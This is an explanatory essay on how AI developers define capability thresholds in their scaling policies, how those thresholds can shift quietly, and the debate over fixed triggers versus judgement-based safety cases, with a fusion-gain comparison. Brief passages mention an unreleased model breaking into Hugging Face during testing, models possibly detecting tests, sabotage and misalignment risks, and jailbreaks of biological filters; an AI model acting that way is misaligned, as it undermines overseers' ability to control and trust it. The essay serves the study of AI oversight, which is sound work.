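# Defining AI capability thresholds so that changes to them are visible

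## What a capability threshold is, and why fusion offers a comparison

A scaling policy is a published framework in which an AI developer ties its safeguards to what its models can do. It centres on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer commits to protecting a model more strongly. One common threshold concerns help with biological weapons, and another concerns the automation of AI research. The protections are mostly barriers to misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and security against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

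METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first policy that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own policies, and four more joined later. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Nine of them contain capability thresholds.

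Companies wrote these documents voluntarily, and the first sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes the word "voluntary". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of that policy by the governance research institute GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the EU's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers from its signatories. In both cases the developer still writes the threshold. It usually also chooses the tests, runs them, judges the results and amends the document afterwards. When one company does all of this, a threshold can change without anyone outside noticing.

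### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer applies a threshold through a series of decisions. It names a threat, describes the ability that would make the threat serious, and chooses an operationalization, a measurable test or rule that stands in for that description. It then runs the tests, makes a determination (a formal decision on whether the model has met the threshold), and applies a safeguard if it has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step for a danger that appears in nearly all these policies, help with biological weapons for people with only basic technical training. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, but the April 2025 text is still a good example.

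The threat that concerns OpenAI is terrorism, meaning more frequent or more likely attacks by non-state actors using known biological or chemical agents. A danger must meet five criteria to be on OpenAI's list. Among other things, it must be measurable, go beyond what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and threaten severe harm, which OpenAI sets at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each criterion is open to argument. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list because it judged that persuasion did not meet the criteria, so persuasion no longer has a threshold.

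A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI gives no figure for how much help is meaningful, and other developers use equally vague terms. Developers also differ on the baseline from which they measure the improvement. The table compares the wording used by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with two Anthropic texts, an older one that METR quoted in its March 2025 edition and one from July 2026.

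| Policy | Who receives the help | How much help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, older wording | People with basic scientific or technical backgrounds, funding and up to a year | Enough to "significantly assist" them | Online resources of 2023 |
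| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

If a threshold has no stated baseline, a developer can compare each new model with whatever is already available, including last year's models. Every release might then add only a little, and none would ever cross the threshold. Fixing the baseline at 2021 or 2023 prevents this.

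To check whether a model has reached the level in its policy, OpenAI uses automated tests that span five stages of making a weapon, from ideation to release, and include matters such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for these tests beforehand, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached that level. Expert probing or laboratory studies can follow. The framework's account of the tests contains no actual scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for including hardly anything about the tests, so that readers have to look in the system cards OpenAI publishes for particular models. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

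A test result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, gives it the best supporting software available, and treats any single result as a lower bound, since attackers may later find better methods. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the models' abilities. But a low score can come from a weak test or a weak model, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

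The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. Its finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation. So OpenAI would still be following its own rules if a model exceeded an indicative threshold and the panel decided that it had not reached the High level.

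If the panel finds that a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must have security controls and protections against misuse in place before release, and the same panel assesses whether these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if it acknowledges the change publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

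### Four ways a threshold can move

The most obvious way to change a threshold is to edit its text. Anthropic did this in May 2026 to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and anyone could find the new wording by comparing the two versions.

A developer can also change how it tests for a threshold without changing the threshold's wording. The first version of Anthropic's policy specified placeholder tasks for testing how well a model works autonomously. In 2024 the company used other tasks without amending the policy, and it later listed this among the instances where it had not fully complied with the letter of the policy. Anthropic believed the substitutes made the assessment stronger, and they may well have, but a reader of the policy would have had no way to know about them.

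Shifts in the standard of evidence are harder to see. Suppose a model does well on half the tests for biological help and badly on the rest. A developer that must rule the ability out will treat the threshold as met, while one that waits for positive proof will not, even if both use the same threshold wording and the same scores. OpenAI's announcements about Astra, a model then unreleased, show the difference. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its framework's highest level, in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that it believed Astra had reached that level. A developer that acted only on the second kind of finding would have started 25 days later.

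Finally, a developer can keep a threshold but remove the consequence of crossing it. Anthropic's description of the novice a model might help, and of how much help counts, is almost word for word the same in July 2026 as in version 2.2 of May 2025, but the commitments around it have changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own, and promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations. For biological weapons, the practical difference may be small, because Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections. Even so, a reader who compared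 only the sentences that define the threshold would miss the change.

### Quiet and open changes

Any of these changes can be quiet or open. A change is quiet if the developer doesn't announce it, gives no reason for it, or understates its size in the announcement. It is open if outsiders can learn that it happened, how large it was and why the developer made it. These terms describe only how visible a change is, so either kind may improve a threshold or make it ineffective.

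Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its automated-research threshold is a fairly clear example of an open change. The threshold covers AI that can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The company published a redline, which marks every difference between the two versions, and explained in its changelog which question had prompted the new wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of its periodic public assessment of catastrophic risks, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to thresholds.

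An earlier edit to the same threshold, in April 2026, is harder to classify. In its online notice, Anthropic described two minor updates and wrote that neither significantly changed the policy's substance. In the July edition's changelog, it gave much the same assessment but also acknowledged that the edit "involves some substantive changes", so people who read only the notice got a slightly milder account. Anthropic announced the complete rewrite of February 2026 and gave its reasons, but in mid-2026 its log had no redline for that version, so readers had to find the individual changes themselves. Even a redline of the policy would miss some changes, since a developer can swap a test or relax a standard of evidence without changing the policy's text.

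### Fusion gain as a comparison

Fusion researchers have faced a related problem for decades. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Researchers usually score an experiment by its gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in. A gain of one is called breakeven. This threshold looks impossible to fudge because Q is a ratio of two physical quantities.

But somebody has to decide which energy counts as "put in", and that decision sets the measurement boundary. The gain is high if researchers count only the energy that reaches the fuel, lower if they count all the laser light delivered to the target, and much lower if they count the electricity behind the whole experiment. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, passed breakeven on the laser-light measure while drawing roughly a hundred times more energy from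 the grid than fusion gave back. Both figures were correct, but someone who heard only the word "breakeven" could not have known which one it referred to.

A capability threshold has similar boundaries. Whether a model gives meaningful help depends on whom it helps, with what tools, for how long and compared with what. A developer that changes one of these can change the answer even if the model stays the same.

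One weakness in the comparison is that energy has agreed units and AI capability does not. Two laboratories that disagree about breakeven can convert each other's figures once both have stated their boundaries. Nobody knows how to convert a score on laboratory troubleshooting questions into a novice's chance of producing a pathogen. Stating the boundary therefore settles most of a dispute in fusion but less of one in AI, where two people can know exactly which test a developer ran and still disagree about whether it measured the dangerous ability.

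The incentives differ as well. Fusion researchers want to cross their line, so they are tempted to claim a crossing early, whereas an AI developer is tempted to deny one because crossing may bring considerable delays and expense. In August 2026, after the first finding about Astra and after another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. It also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% more computing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

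Developers do not always give in to that temptation. OpenAI itself declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold. Declaring a crossing may also advertise a powerful model, so developers probably face pressure in both directions. Fusion can show how a boundary slips, but it is a poor guide to how often AI developers would let one slip, or in which direction.

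People hold four competing views on how to prevent unnoticed changes to a threshold. Some want developers to fix the triggers in advance, including the tests and scores, so that nobody can reinterpret them when a model comes close. Others think that tests go out of date too quickly for this, and that thresholds need judgement and open revision. Others want outsiders to control the definition, so that the company bound by a threshold cannot rewrite it. And some want policies to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, because compute, unlike ability, has a unit of measurement. They disagree about what a measurement should include, whether a term can keep its meaning while the science behind it changes, who may rewrite a threshold and what record they must leave, and who decides that a model has crossed it and what has to follow.

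## The view that triggers should be fixed in advance

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, set out this form in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. People who want triggers fixed in advance think a developer should choose both the test for X and the response Y before the model exists.

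Supporters of this view mainly argue that a company has more motive to dismiss a bad result when a release is near. Before training, nobody there knows whether a strict test will cause problems, but shortly before a release everybody does, and a bad result may mean months of delay. Staff who want to ship will look for reasons not to count the result, and they will usually find some, because every test has flaws. Perhaps the task was unrealistic, or the model succeeded only once. Some of these reasons may be good, but a company that is waiting to release can't easily tell which, so it should debate earlier which reasons would count.

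Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its policy, offers some evidence that the pressure is real. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He has since turned against binding commitments, and he led the rewrite that removed them. But Anthropic had stopped prespecifying its tests in October 2024, so the pressure he felt concerned thresholds that were described in words and assessed case by case. A defender of fixed triggers can fairly answer that pressure does the most harm when thresholds leave the most room for interpretation.

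Another reason to fix triggers in advance is that safeguards take a long time to build. Nobody has a reliable way to stop jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules, and protecting a model's weights from determined thieves may take years. A company that decides which safeguards it needs only after it has trained a dangerous model will not have them ready in time.

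METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) added a political argument. People who think AI could soon be extremely dangerous and people who think it is too early to worry can support the same commitment, because it halts development only if dangerous capabilities appear. METR said this depends on the evaluations being accurate enough. From the start, it also wanted each policy to ensure that changes to the policy don't happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

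METR allowed one exception, which the developer would write beforehand, like the rule. In some scenarios, a developer might keep scaling if it considered the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had run out of other ways to prevent it. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

### Tripwires and the tests behind them

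Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, called capability X a "tripwire". He proposed six tripwires, covering weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and the automation of AI research, and gave criteria for choosing them. A tripwire should correspond to a plausible threat that might arise fairly soon and would be hard to guard against. The possible damage should be very high, which he put at a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The tripwire's description should be precise enough to guide the design of a test.

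He found the companies' own thresholds, with phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", too vague for this. The vagueness did little harm while models were weak, because a model that fails easy biology questions is far below the threshold on any reading. Once models pass the easy questions, someone has to design a harder test, and the wording gives little guidance on how hard it should be.

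Karnofsky's remedy is to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For chemical and biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making one. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he gives illustrative numbers for this tripwire. The model crosses it if an amateur with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months would have more than a 10% chance of success with the model's help. With numbers like these, anyone who compared the old and new texts would easily see a later change from 10% to 20%.

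Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers would mostly run cheaper tests. A cheaper test is useful if any model that could pass the limit eval could also pass it, because failing it is then evidence that the model is well below the tripwire. A model that passes the limit eval might still be of little help to a real attacker, but the developer would no longer have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. This decides how to treat the uncertainty before anyone has a release to defend. He offered this as a sketch, and disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.

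When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, objected that the company was replacing precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions. SaferAI argued that outsiders would have to trust Anthropic where they could previously have checked it against metrics. The first policy contained many numbers, which are examples of what a fixed trigger involves in practice.

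### How Anthropic's first policy worked

In September 2023 Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic was still developing tests for misuse with outside experts, but it did fix part of the baseline. It would compare its models with sources such as search engines and textbooks, not other companies' language models, so that it could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

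It listed five tasks for autonomy. The model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal access keys, write a worm that spreads across badly protected machines, plant a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model, break into a vulnerable server, and add a feature to Flask, a web-programming tool. Anthropic aimed for tasks that would take a competent expert two to eight hours and allowed the model about $1,000 of computing per attempt.

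A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the five tasks, meaning three or more. This made the threshold cautious, because a model could meet it with a low success rate. If a model succeeds on 10% of its tries at every task, and the tries are independent, it passes any given task with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%, and meets the threshold about 77% of the time. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without great effort.

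Anthropic timed the tests by effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. If a company doubles its training compute and finds a method that makes each operation twice as productive, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to track it through growth in the models' abilities, such as how well they predict text they have not seen.

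Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training runs, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. Let D be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at D/6. In the worst case, a model is tested just below D/6 and training continues for another fourfold rise before the next test, which takes the model to 4D/6, or two-thirds of D. Effective compute can then grow by a further factor of 1.5 before it reaches D, which leaves room for training to continue while the testers work. Since a finished model can also improve through better tools, prompts or fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), Anthropic also promised to test every three months.

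Anthropic also fixed its response in advance. If a test triggered and the containment measures for the next level were ready, the company would activate them and continue. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate, and its next step would depend on what it found.

| Finding during the pause | Response |
|---|---|
| The test was too cautious and the model is not close to the next level | Write new tests and amend the policy before training continues |
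| The model is close to the next level | Keep training paused until the policy defines that level and its containment measures are in place |
| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down the weights at once, and have senior staff consider deleting them |

The board had to approve any amendment, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic. The company also had to record the change in the public document before acting on it.

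The policy that Anthropic revised in 2024 fixed the rules around its tests more firmly than the tests themselves. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post about the revision, wrote that the old policy had not specified any evaluation in full detail. This is a slight overstatement, since the autonomy tasks came with prompts and criteria for success. But Anthropic had called those tasks placeholders that would "almost certainly change substantially", and the tests for biological misuse did not yet exist.

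### The first year under fixed rules

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed several lapses, including the missing testing techniques described earlier. It judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

Anthropic ran one round of tests three days late. It explained that the delay had given its teams time to draw out the model's abilities better, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months. The three-day delay was trivial for safety, but it could be identified as a lapse only because the policy gave a specific interval instead of promising to test "regularly".

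Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks without announcing it, and blamed an ambiguity in the text, which could be read as requiring an amendment. Even if the new tasks were better, fixed triggers should prevent this sort of change, because a company that may substitute a better test without notice could also substitute an easier one. A dated notice showing the old and new tasks side by side would have solved most of the problem.

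The sixfold buffer looked like the most rigorous part of the policy, but it failed because no measurement supported it. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough estimates. It admitted that current techniques could not confidently predict a buffer. To know that a test triggers at D/6, someone must know D, which nobody has yet located. Better discipline or clearer wording would not have fixed this problem, which counts against the assumption that a policy with more numbers is always easier to check.

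Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. A defender of fixed triggers would agree about the tracking but resist much of the call for flexibility. The late tests and the swapped tasks were failures to follow or amend a rule, and they don't show that the rule was bad.

### When a fixed test is wrong

The main objection is that a test chosen years ahead may measure the wrong thing. It can miss the danger. For example, Anthropic worried about models that gather money through fraud, yet none of its five tasks required the model to deal with another person. The test can also be triggered too early. METR conceded in 2023 that people might fail to build evaluations that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms, and Anthropic later decided that autonomy at the level of its 2023 tasks did not call for level 3 safeguards.

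The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has fired correctly or too early. It lists triggers that people would have written in 2020, including a pause if AI shows what looks like deception or feigns agreement with its training. Since models have now done or nearly done the things on the list, the post concludes that companies should pause. Some readers will take this as proof that everyone's standards have slipped, while others will think that people in 2020 would have picked signs much weaker than the danger they feared. Neither group can persuade the other without a written explanation of why a trigger was set at a particular point, so a fixed trigger needs its reasons recorded with it.

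Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, gives the fullest reply to the objection. He now takes such policies seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects Anthropic to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects Anthropic to treat it as having crossed. He would like companies to honour thresholds in the harmless cases too, because "that is what commitments are for", because people rushing towards a release will rationalize, and because Anthropic sets an example for others. If a company follows a trigger only when it already agrees with it, the trigger adds nothing to the company's judgement.

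Mowshowitz thinks companies should be able to loosen thresholds, because if nobody could ever loosen a rule, nobody would risk writing a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening, especially when a pending event has prompted it, and he wants companies to make some real sacrifices to follow a rule even when they have come to think it is dumb. He grants that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem to be good decisions about releases, so his case rests on what the habit of adjusting thresholds would permit later.

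Anthropic's first policy only partly met this standard. Loosening a test was difficult and visible because the company had to pause training, get the board's approval and publish an amendment. But it could do this right after a model had triggered the test, when it would most want to find that the test had been too cautious. A stricter rule would apply the safeguards to the model that triggered the test and allow a looser test only from the next model onward.

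Whether a company could accept that rule depends on how disruptive a false alarm would be. Putting extra filters on a harmless model costs money and irritates some users, but a company can reasonably accept that to keep the rule credible. Karnofsky argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could not soon achieve the security implied by the higher levels without pausing development, potentially for years, or accepting limits with a similar effect. Few companies would do either in response to a threshold crossing they believed to be harmless, and a commitment to do so does little to restrain a company if nobody expects it to comply.

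## The view that thresholds need judgement and open revision

A developer can also define a threshold by describing the danger it wants to catch, without fixing a test beforehand. It then argues in writing whether each new model falls below the threshold. Supporters accept that a company under commercial pressure may reason badly. But they think a fixed test can do more harm, because a company can follow the test exactly, release a dangerous model, and never have to explain why it thought the model was safe.

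Engineers in other industries already write arguments of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For a capability threshold, the simplest safety case is an argument that the model is not close to having the dangerous capability. Anthropic calls this an affirmative case.

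An affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, a model that passed only two of the five autonomy tasks stayed below the threshold, whatever else it could do. A developer making an affirmative case must address all the evidence, including a worrying result from an unplanned test. If there is too little evidence to decide, the case fails and the safeguards apply.

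In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and similar weapons was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomized trial. If Anthropic had waited for such evidence, it would have gone without those protections the whole time.

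### From prespecified tests to affirmative cases

Anthropic made affirmative cases a requirement in October 2024. Its policy changelog gives three reasons for dropping prespecified tests: they may miss new risks, they may be too conservative compared with the real threshold of concern, and the most accurate tests change so often that getting the board to approve each one beforehand was impractical.

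The first two reasons are good if a wrong test would otherwise decide the outcome. The third is weaker because it concerns only who approves a test. Anthropic could have let its staff change tests without the board's approval and still published each change before using it.

Anthropic replaced the old numbers with general requirements. Testers had to try as hard as a likely attacker would to draw out a model's abilities, and informally estimate how further training and research might improve its scores. The company also began compiling its evidence in Capability Reports, and added internal critique and advice from outside experts. It argued that the old three-month testing schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

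Anthropic kept one fixed threshold, the 2023 one for autonomy, but weakened it to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but the safeguards would not apply automatically. A checkpoint can be fairly crude because a false alarm leads only to some extra investigation.

In the same revision that made the measurement flexible, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

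### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 changed the consequence, and Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for this change. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on several developers. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for, so it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The table shows three of the four thresholds in the February text.

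| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI with opportunities for serious sabotage | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
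| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, full logs of critical AI development work, and systematic checks of the models' behaviour | A strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously for the first two thresholds, but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry but can't promise any particular level of safety. The gap between its plan and its recommendation is therefore widest for the most capable models.

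Anthropic recommends that developers make "strong arguments" because it had found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models. Its older policies set particular controls for each AI Safety Level. Now a developer chooses its own controls and argues that they are enough. The policy still lists some likely parts of such an argument, such as evidence that attackers can't reliably get around the restrictions on a model.

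Competition between developers explains why a company might refuse to promise a pause, but not why thresholds should lack fixed tests, since a company could publish exact tests and still decline to stop when a model met them. Anthropic argues for flexible measurement because of the shortcomings of tests and of lists. A reader can therefore accept the rewrite's position on pauses and reject its position on measurement, or the reverse.

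### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, and that a voluntary pause was never among the main goals when he and METR developed the idea. They wanted to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks people were wrong to believe that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, but he says that they easily got this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

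Karnofsky doubts that AI companies can know in advance where the dangers lie. A rigid commitment helps a company avoid doing the wrong thing if it predicted the future well, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. He used to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough for its warning to persuade others. Anthropic's experience since May 2025 convinced him that there is instead a wide grey zone where a company can't show whether the risk is low or high. He expects that if a company paused there, others would accuse it of raising a false alarm.

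He also argues that harsh consequences make assessments less honest. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause, which created the pressure he described. The people who write a Risk Report only have to state how large the risk is. They have less reason to distort their answer, because an unwelcome one would not stop the company's work.

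Karnofsky argues that a less binding policy can still change behaviour, and cites the company's work against jailbreaks as evidence. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate on it, and he believes they did so because the policy had made it a public goal. A critic replying to his post questioned how much they had achieved, guessing that an attacker needs about ten hours to get past the protections on most models. Another commenter, whose team had found and reported a way past the biological filters, estimated that this took about 40 person-hours. Even modest protections would support his narrower claim that a public goal can get work done.

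Written explanations had a similar effect. After Anthropic published a report on its level 3 safeguards, staff who wanted to change one often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This is probably the best argument for open revision, because a company that has to explain its changes in public has a reason to drop those it can't defend, including ones that no fixed rule would have covered.

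This view fits poorly with Karnofsky's 2024 tripwires, which he wanted to be precise enough to guide the design of a test. When a commenter raised his earlier work, he replied that it had always relied on government policy for its effect and had generally discussed escape clauses, like the exception in METR's proposal. His primer for the Carnegie Endowment does suggest such a clause, so he has been consistent about unilateral pauses, but he has changed his mind about precision. He now thinks that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had believed, and that policies that look "frustratingly vague" can have a huge effect at the right company.

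### Judgement at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company does not appear to have replaced, already leaves decisions on each model to the judgement of its advisory group and leadership. In May 2026 the company still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it had decided that it needed something broader, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

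That month, OpenAI acted quickly on a judgement. As soon as it found that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

Judgement can also fail. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and it was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Constantin, said the company had underestimated what that model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its model Sol. This is closer to a fixed rule, because staff still have to judge which models are as capable as Sol but no longer choose which of those models' runs seem risky enough to watch.

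In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

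Google DeepMind combines defined levels with judgement about what to do at each. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, April 2026) keeps Critical Capability Levels as the main thresholds and adds lower ones called Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, a model that reaches a tracked level sets off a "proportionate" process of assessment and mitigation before the risk becomes critical. Someone at the company has to decide what is proportionate, much as Anthropic's staff had to decide what should follow from its checkpoint.

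Google DeepMind (2025) describes its assessments as holistic. They cover the risks and the model's abilities, and end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before the company deploys a model broadly. The people who decide therefore still work for the developer.

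### What a written case can be checked against

Readers can inspect much of the reasoning in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, Anthropic divides its argument into eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims beneath them. One is that known misalignment will do little expected harm, and another is that the company has considered enough possible threats. The section also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models detect tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can therefore dispute a particular claim and check whether the conclusion holds without it, which a test score alone would not allow.

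One claim supporting Anthropic's argument is that its training methods are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe, pervasive misalignment without its knowledge. Even a reader who agrees may not know whether "somewhat unlikely" is good enough. That depends on how much risk is acceptable and how sure the developer has to be, and inspecting the argument more closely won't settle either question. Anthropic concedes in its policy that different parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate.

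OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards for not stating how much assurance the safeguards must give, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Karnofsky compares the system he would like to the one run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which developers are free to choose how they show that risks are low. The comparison supports flexibility about evidence, but a drug maker can't approve its own drug, while under company policies each AI company judges its own arguments. The FDA also applies its standard to many applicants, so a sudden drop in the standard would be visible across cases. Readers of an AI company's arguments can only compare the latest one with those the same company accepted before.

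That comparison is still worth making, and it depends on good records. Anthropic has published a redline for each of the four revisions since February. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives former goals from its public plan for improving safeguards. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build by January 2027 an internal method for finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic reported meeting this goal in October, and readers can still check the result against the original wording. The goal was easy to grade because it had a baseline and a deadline, which few of the thresholds in these policies have.

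### Whether a flexible promise is still a commitment

Critics argue that a company has committed to nothing if it can rewrite a condition whenever the condition becomes inconvenient. One critic, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The critic compared Anthropic to a website operator who promises never to share private messages, then amends the privacy policy and shares them. The operator would say the policy had always allowed amendments, but few users would accept that defence.

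Evan Hubinger, one of the employees the critic quoted, answered that the policy's text was clear and that he had only been explaining when it required a pause, not whether Anthropic might change it. He added that he had always expected such policies to matter mainly by leading to regulation, which he now thinks is extremely unlikely. He may not have misled anyone, but he largely concedes the critic's point about what the promise was worth.

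Karnofsky answers that revising the policy was hard. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. He wants some friction to remain, but he wants it to depend on the merits of the change: "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". However, outsiders could not see most of that effort, and the four revisions since then took less than five months in total. They were much smaller than the February 2026 rewrite, but at least two of them changed the definition of a threshold.

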